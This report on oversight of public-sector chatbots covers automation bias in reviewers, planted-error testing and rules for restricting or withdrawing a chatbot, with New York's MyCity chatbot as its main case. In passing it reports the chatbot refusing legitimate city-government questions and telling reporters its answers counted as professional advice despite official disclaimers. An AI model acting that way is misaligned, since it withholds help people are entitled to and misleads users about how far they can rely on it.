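General training in AI is a weak defence against trusting a chatbot too readily. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases. This group scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for those with error-free recommendations. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have prevented a larger gap.

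Practice at the task looks more promising. Jain and colleagues' raters improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy over successive rounds of fact-checking. By then the evidence display no longer helped them, and the display with the software's verdict and confidence made them worse. An institution should therefore expect to change its review screen as its reviewers gain experience. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training on cases known to be wrong, and says that overriding a system must not harm the careers of staff who have throughput targets.

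Managers shouldn't let staff decide for themselves whether they need training. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports an experiment in which people searched for information with a chatbot. When the chatbot was wrong, participants who reported more familiarity were less accurate, as were those who trusted it more.

A warning on a particular answer can also help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases, three of them with deliberate errors in ChatGPT's recommendations. Some physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. But the signal, like any judge model's rating, may be green for a wrong deadline that the chatbot copied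 from last year's fee page.

### Planting known errors

An institution can directly measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors for them to find. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts such empirical tests with checklists, which can confirm that a trained reviewer is in place but not that she notices errors.

The best test material is real wrong answers from the chatbot's log, updated to current rules, because invented ones tend to be too obvious. The test also needs right answers that look wrong, such as the early deadline for a six-week course. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* points out that a test that counts only the errors caught rewards suspicion. A reviewer could get full marks on such a test by rejecting every answer.

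Testing reviewers with planted errors takes little staff time if the institution can wait about a year for the result. Suppose a university's reviewers read 100 answers a week and the central team adds two planted errors. Each error takes ten minutes to prepare and three to read, so the test takes 26 minutes a week. After 50 weeks the reviewers have seen 100 planted errors. If they caught 60, their true catch rate is probably between 50% and 69%.

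The result is much less precise for a single reviewer. If five reviewers share the work, each sees 20 planted errors, and a reviewer who catches 12 could have a true catch rate from 39% to 78%. A perfect score on only a few errors is even less informative. A common statistical correction adds 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the number of errors, so four out of four becomes 90%. If a manager ranked staff on such figures, the ranking would mostly reflect luck.

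Planting more errors produces a result sooner, but it may make reviewers more alert than usual, which would make the measured catch rate too high. Biro and colleagues put errors in 22% of their drafts, and the Pakistani trial put them in half of its cases. If only 1% of a chatbot's real answers are wrong, even two planted errors in every hundred answers triple the number of errors a reviewer sees.

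The most serious danger is that a planted error reaches a real person. The central team should use old questions that nobody is waiting on, and the software should block a planted draft even after a reviewer approves it. The team must also keep planted text out of the searchable collection and the error statistics. Afterwards, it must tell reviewers which answers were planted, so that they don't remember a false rule as true.

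Planting errors also means deceiving colleagues, which can damage their trust in the central team. The deception is easier to justify if staff agree to the tests in advance and the team withholds only which answers are planted. Results should go to the reviewers first, and to managers only as group totals. If a clerk could lose her job over a low score, she would have good reason to reject every draft she was unsure about, and students would wait longer even when the draft was correct.

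## Deciding when to restrict or withdraw a chatbot

A financial aid office might test its reviewers with planted errors and find that they miss four wrong answers in ten. If too many wrong answers still get through after the office has trained its reviewers and corrected its pages, it has to stop the chatbot from answering some or all questions.

An error that comes back after a repair is a warning sign. The first time it returns, staff may have missed an old PDF. If the same wrong answer returns after a second repair, they probably haven't found the cause, and users shouldn't keep getting that answer while staff try again.

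Errors can also appear faster than staff can fix them. In an invented example, staff fix ten faults a week but find 14 new ones, so 40 known faults remain after ten weeks. If each fault misleads five people a week, 200 people a week get an answer that the institution knows is wrong. Overtime would clear the backlog, but new faults would soon build up again.

If no department is responsible for a subject, the chatbot's answers about it can look accurate in the statistics because nobody is able to mark them wrong. If no department will take the subject on, the chatbot shouldn't answer questions about it, even if no user has complained.

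Some mistakes are so harmful that a single one justifies restricting or withdrawing a chatbot. The charity that ran the chatbot Tessa withdrew it without waiting to measure an error rate, after an activist reported that it had given dangerous dieting advice.

New York City's chatbot for business owners showed most of these signs, and the city kept it online for more than two years.

### The MyCity chatbot

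Mayor Eric Adams announced the MyCity chatbot on 16 October 2023. According to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023), it was a pilot that would give business owners "trusted information" from more than 2,000 web pages, including advice on avoiding fines. The Department of Small Business Services developed the site with the Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI), the city's central technology agency, but other agencies set many of the rules. In the same announcement, Andrew Rigie, head of a restaurant and bar association, named five agencies that each set requirements for a restaurant.

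The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026), a reprint of a March 2024 investigation, describes tests of the chatbot by reporters and a housing specialist at a legal aid organisation.

| Subject | The chatbot's answer | The rule |
|---|---|---|
| Housing vouchers | Landlords need not accept tenants who pay with them | Landlords must accept them, except in some small buildings where they or their family live |
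| Lockouts | A landlord may lock out a tenant | A landlord may not, once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
| Rent | Landlords may charge any amount | Many apartments have legal limits |
| Tips | Employers may take workers' tips | They may not, though tips sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| Cash | A restaurant may refuse it | A 2020 law requires businesses to accept it |

New York City's chatbot could not give the correct minimum wage, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Its answers also varied. It once correctly told a reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten of the newsroom's staff asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. The city advised users to check answers against the links provided, but the chatbot often gave none.

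On 2 April 2024 Adams said the chatbot would stay online while staff fixed it. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that the city strengthened its warnings, calling the chatbot a beta product and telling users not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. When reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it said yes. The previous month Kevin Kim, the commissioner of small business services, had discussed the Air Canada case on a panel and said government could not "lose that kind of trust even one time".

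The day after Adams defended the chatbot, the Associated Press tested it again. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot*, reports that the chatbot wrongly said an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. It also said a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten, and recommended telling the customers.

That summer OTI replaced the chatbot's model, GPT-3.5, with GPT-4. It also tightened controls on questions outside the chatbot's scope, Matthew Fraser, the city's chief technology officer, told the city council in September. citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024) transcribes the exchange, in which council member Jennifer Gutiérrez said that people had received inaccurate information about permits as recently as the week before. Fraser still planned to extend the chatbot beyond small business, according to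 citymeetings.nyc's *Future updates and expansion of MyCity's chatbot capabilities* (2024). In March 2025 OTI added material from 311, the city's information and complaints service.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot was still unreliable. OTI's own staff had reviewed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered and found that it failed to answer 23. When the auditors asked about a restaurant's rubbish, the chatbot refused to answer, but it gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question word for word. A question about summer camps failed when it included "kid 5 year old" and worked when the phrase was changed to "5 year old kid".

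OTI replied that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate and that only about 2.25% of responses drew negative feedback. Users had asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 50 of the 70 who rated an answer were unhappy. Dividing 50 by 2,200 gives almost exactly OTI's figure, but this counts everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. The auditors preferred 50 out of 70, or 71%, which probably overstates dissatisfaction because annoyed users have more reason to leave a rating. They also calculated that OTI's accuracy for August would have been between 84.8% and 92.7% if it had counted all the questions.

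Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026. Later that month, while discussing a $12 billion budget gap, he called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup reports that building its foundations cost nearly $600,000 and that its maintenance costs were unclear. The $100 million in the audit is for the whole MyCity portal. By 4 February the city had taken the chatbot down.

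New York City's chatbot remains closed. The New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists it as decommissioned in February, and Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026) called it "since-abandoned" in July. The city closed it 22 months after the first tests, when a new mayor was looking for savings and a member of his transition team had read the news coverage. The chatbot's cost of half a million dollars was about 0.004% of the budget gap, so its errors were a much better reason to close it.

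### The city's defence

Adams argued that developers improve new technology by letting people use it and find the faults. Leslie Brown, an OTI spokesperson, said the chatbot had already given thousands of people timely, accurate answers. She added that the site clearly marked it as a pilot and told users to check its responses, according to TechRadar's *A New York business chatbot is sending out some particularly bad information*. Fraser told the council that his staff had searched the logs for the questions in the news reports and found very few cases beyond those reported.

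Public use reveals errors that nobody would think to test for, such as the chatbot's answer about rat-bitten cheese. But anyone who knew housing law could have found before launch that the city's chatbot was wrong about housing vouchers. Fraser's search was worth doing, but it covered only the questions that reporters had happened to try.

A pilot also needs limits, such as the cap on users in one test of GOV.UK Chat. New York opened its chatbot to every business owner in the city, and OTI told the auditors it had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta. Fraser told the council that OTI had done substantial testing before launch, but the auditors received only a one-page summary, which was too brief to show whether anyone had tested for wrong or inconsistent answers.

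### What city staff could have corrected

Staff could have corrected the answers about cash and the minimum wage in an afternoon, because each rule is short enough to state in a fixed answer. A fixed answer about vouchers would have needed one more sentence for the small-building exception, and every question that matched it would have received the same answer.

Staff who knew the rules couldn't fix other faults. When the chatbot said that no regulations required businesses to accept cash, it may have found no passage about cash and taken that as proof that no law existed. If so, it could make the same mistake on any subject its sources didn't cover, and staff can't write a page for every law in advance. Only the central team could have changed the instructions or the search, or investigated why word order affected the answers.

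Even the central team's repairs may have had side effects. The chatbot refused some questions about rubbish collection and business licences, saying it knew only about city government, although these are city government matters. The auditors don't attribute these refusals to the tighter controls, but an overly broad limit on scope would produce them.

It was also unclear who owned the chatbot. When a council member asked in October 2024 whether its answers were now accurate, OTI's Alex Foard said that he was "not the business owner of that particular tool". According to citymeetings.nyc's *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy* (2024), he said errors had fallen but gave no figure, and left it to the tool's business owners to judge how effective it was. No housing or labour official appears in these exchanges, although the worst answers were about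 their rules.

The city could probably have checked every answer. At three minutes each, reading all 2,200 answers from July and August 2025 would have taken 110 hours, or about 12 hours a week. The harder part would have been getting several agencies to contribute those hours.

### Steps between full service and closure

An institution can restrict a chatbot in several ways before switching it off. The roles in this table are suggestions.

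| Step | What users still get | Who can take it at once | Who must hear the same day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a subject | A notice with a contact, and normal answers on everything else | The answer owner or a deputy | The central team and whoever will receive the questions |
| Give only links | Pages that the search finds | The answer owner | The central team |
| Use fixed answers only | Approved replies to common questions | The answer owner for one subject, the central team for all | Every affected answer owner |
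| Send the subject to staff | A person's reply, perhaps the next day | The answer owner, if the receiving office has already agreed | The receiving office, before questions arrive |
| Return to an earlier version | The service as it was before a bad change | The central team | All answer owners and the vendor |
| Switch off | A notice with other ways to get help | The central team's duty officer | Senior management, all departments and the vendor |

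Staff should choose the smallest step that stops the harm. Replacing the chatbot's answers with links works well if the pages are right and the model misreads them, but poorly if the search finds the wrong pages. *The 311 app has AI now. It kinda sucks* (Donnelly, 2026) describes a New Yorker with a foul smell in his building who typed "sewer backup" into the AI search in the city's 311 app and didn't get the right result.

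A chatbot with preset answers can support a busy service. New York's youth department has used one since 2020, and it handles an average of 2,100 requests a day, according to Route Fifty. By comparison, the MyCity chatbot received about 35 questions a day in the summer of 2025.

Referring questions on a subject to staff works only if somebody replies. In October 2026, Mamdani's administration proposed requiring companies with automated customer service to let customers talk to a person and to help them in a "reasonable and timely manner" (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). A public office could reasonably hold itself to the same standard.

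Returning to an earlier version helps when a recent change caused the fault. It would not have helped MyCity in 2024, since the earlier version used the weaker model. Reverting can also restore outdated pages, so answer owners should retest their most important questions.

One person should be able to stop answers on a subject, but restarting them should take two, the answer owner and someone from the central team. This is because a mistaken restart puts a harmful answer back, which is worse than the few hours of inconvenience a mistaken block causes. The institution also needs its own off switch, because a vendor's support desk may be closed over the weekend. Users should see a notice that names the blocked subject and gives another source of help, rather than an unexplained refusal like those on America.gov.

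### A rule for a financial aid office

Staff are more likely to act in time if they have agreed in advance what will trigger each step. The example rule below, for a university's financial aid chatbot, uses invented thresholds.

| Test | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | One confirmed answer that could cost a student $1,000 or a term's aid | Block the subject within an hour, and reopen it with an approved fixed answer |
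| Recurrence | The same error returns twice within 30 days of the first repair | Fixed answers only on that subject until the central team finds the cause |
| Repair time | An error that could cost a student less than $1,000 is still live after two working days, or a harmless one after ten | Links only on that subject |
| Spread | Errors that meet the harm threshold on three subjects within 30 days | Fixed answers only for the whole chatbot |
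| Closure | Another such error after that, or nobody will own the fixed answers | Switch off |

At 09:20, an aid officer reads in the log that the chatbot told a student she could drop to two courses and keep her full grant, when she would actually lose $1,850. The officer blocks questions about course load and aid at 09:40, and at 11:00 the office publishes a fixed answer: "Dropping a course can reduce your grant. Please talk to us before you drop it." The chatbot continues to answer questions about application forms. If the log identifies the student, the officer also contacts her.

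The rule would have restricted the whole MyCity chatbot to fixed answers in March 2024, on the day The Markup published its tests. The answers about lockouts, tips and vouchers could each have cost somebody far more than $1,000, and three affected subjects were enough to restrict the whole chatbot. If no agency had then agreed to take responsibility for the answers on housing and labour, the city would have switched it off. The repair-time test gives the same result, because the new model did not arrive until that summer. The recurrence test is inconclusive, because the city never published which answers it had repaired or when.

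This test is easy to pass because MyCity's errors were flagrant and the rule was written with hindsight. GOV.UK Chat is a harder case. It handled about 15,000 questions in seven weeks. If 10% of its answers were inaccurate and one in fifty of those was seriously harmful (an invented share), it would have given 30 seriously harmful answers. The spread test would probably have reduced a mostly accurate national service to fixed answers within its first month. A service of that size should set its thresholds as error rates for each subject, and still immediately block any subject where a harmful answer appears.

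### What users lose

Restricting a chatbot also deprives users of correct answers. If the lowest of the auditors' accuracy figures, 84.8%, held for both July and August 2025, New Yorkers got nearly 1,900 answers in those months that OTI counted as accurate. After the closure, the city directed visitors to NYC.gov, where they had to find the right page themselves. This is a loss for shop owners who work all day and do their paperwork late at night.

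An institution can compare the two costs. If *e* is the share of answers on a subject that are wrong, *L* the average loss from a wrong answer and *d* the average cost to a user of doing without the chatbot, restricting the subject does more good than harm when

*e* × *L* > *d*.

If a wrong answer about grants costs a student $1,000 and waiting until morning for the aid office costs her $5 worth of time, the office should restrict the subject when more than 0.5% of answers are wrong. For library hours, where a wrong answer wastes a $10 trip, the break-even point is 50%.

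But some students will give up when the chatbot sends them elsewhere. If one in twenty never contacts the office and misses a $1,000 grant as a result, *d* rises to $55 and the break-even error rate rises to 5.5%. A chatbot that gets 3% of grant questions wrong would then do less harm than the restriction. An approved fixed answer is often the best option, because *d* is close to zero for everyone whose question it covers.

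Closing a chatbot doesn't help people who have already acted on a wrong answer. The MyCity chatbot's page told users that the city would delete most of their data within 30 days, and Fraser told the council that OTI kept nothing that identified users, according to citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (2024). The city therefore had no list of users to notify. In such a case, the closing notice should state the worst errors and the correct rules, since a restaurant owner who read in 2024 that she could keep her staff's tips may still be keeping them.
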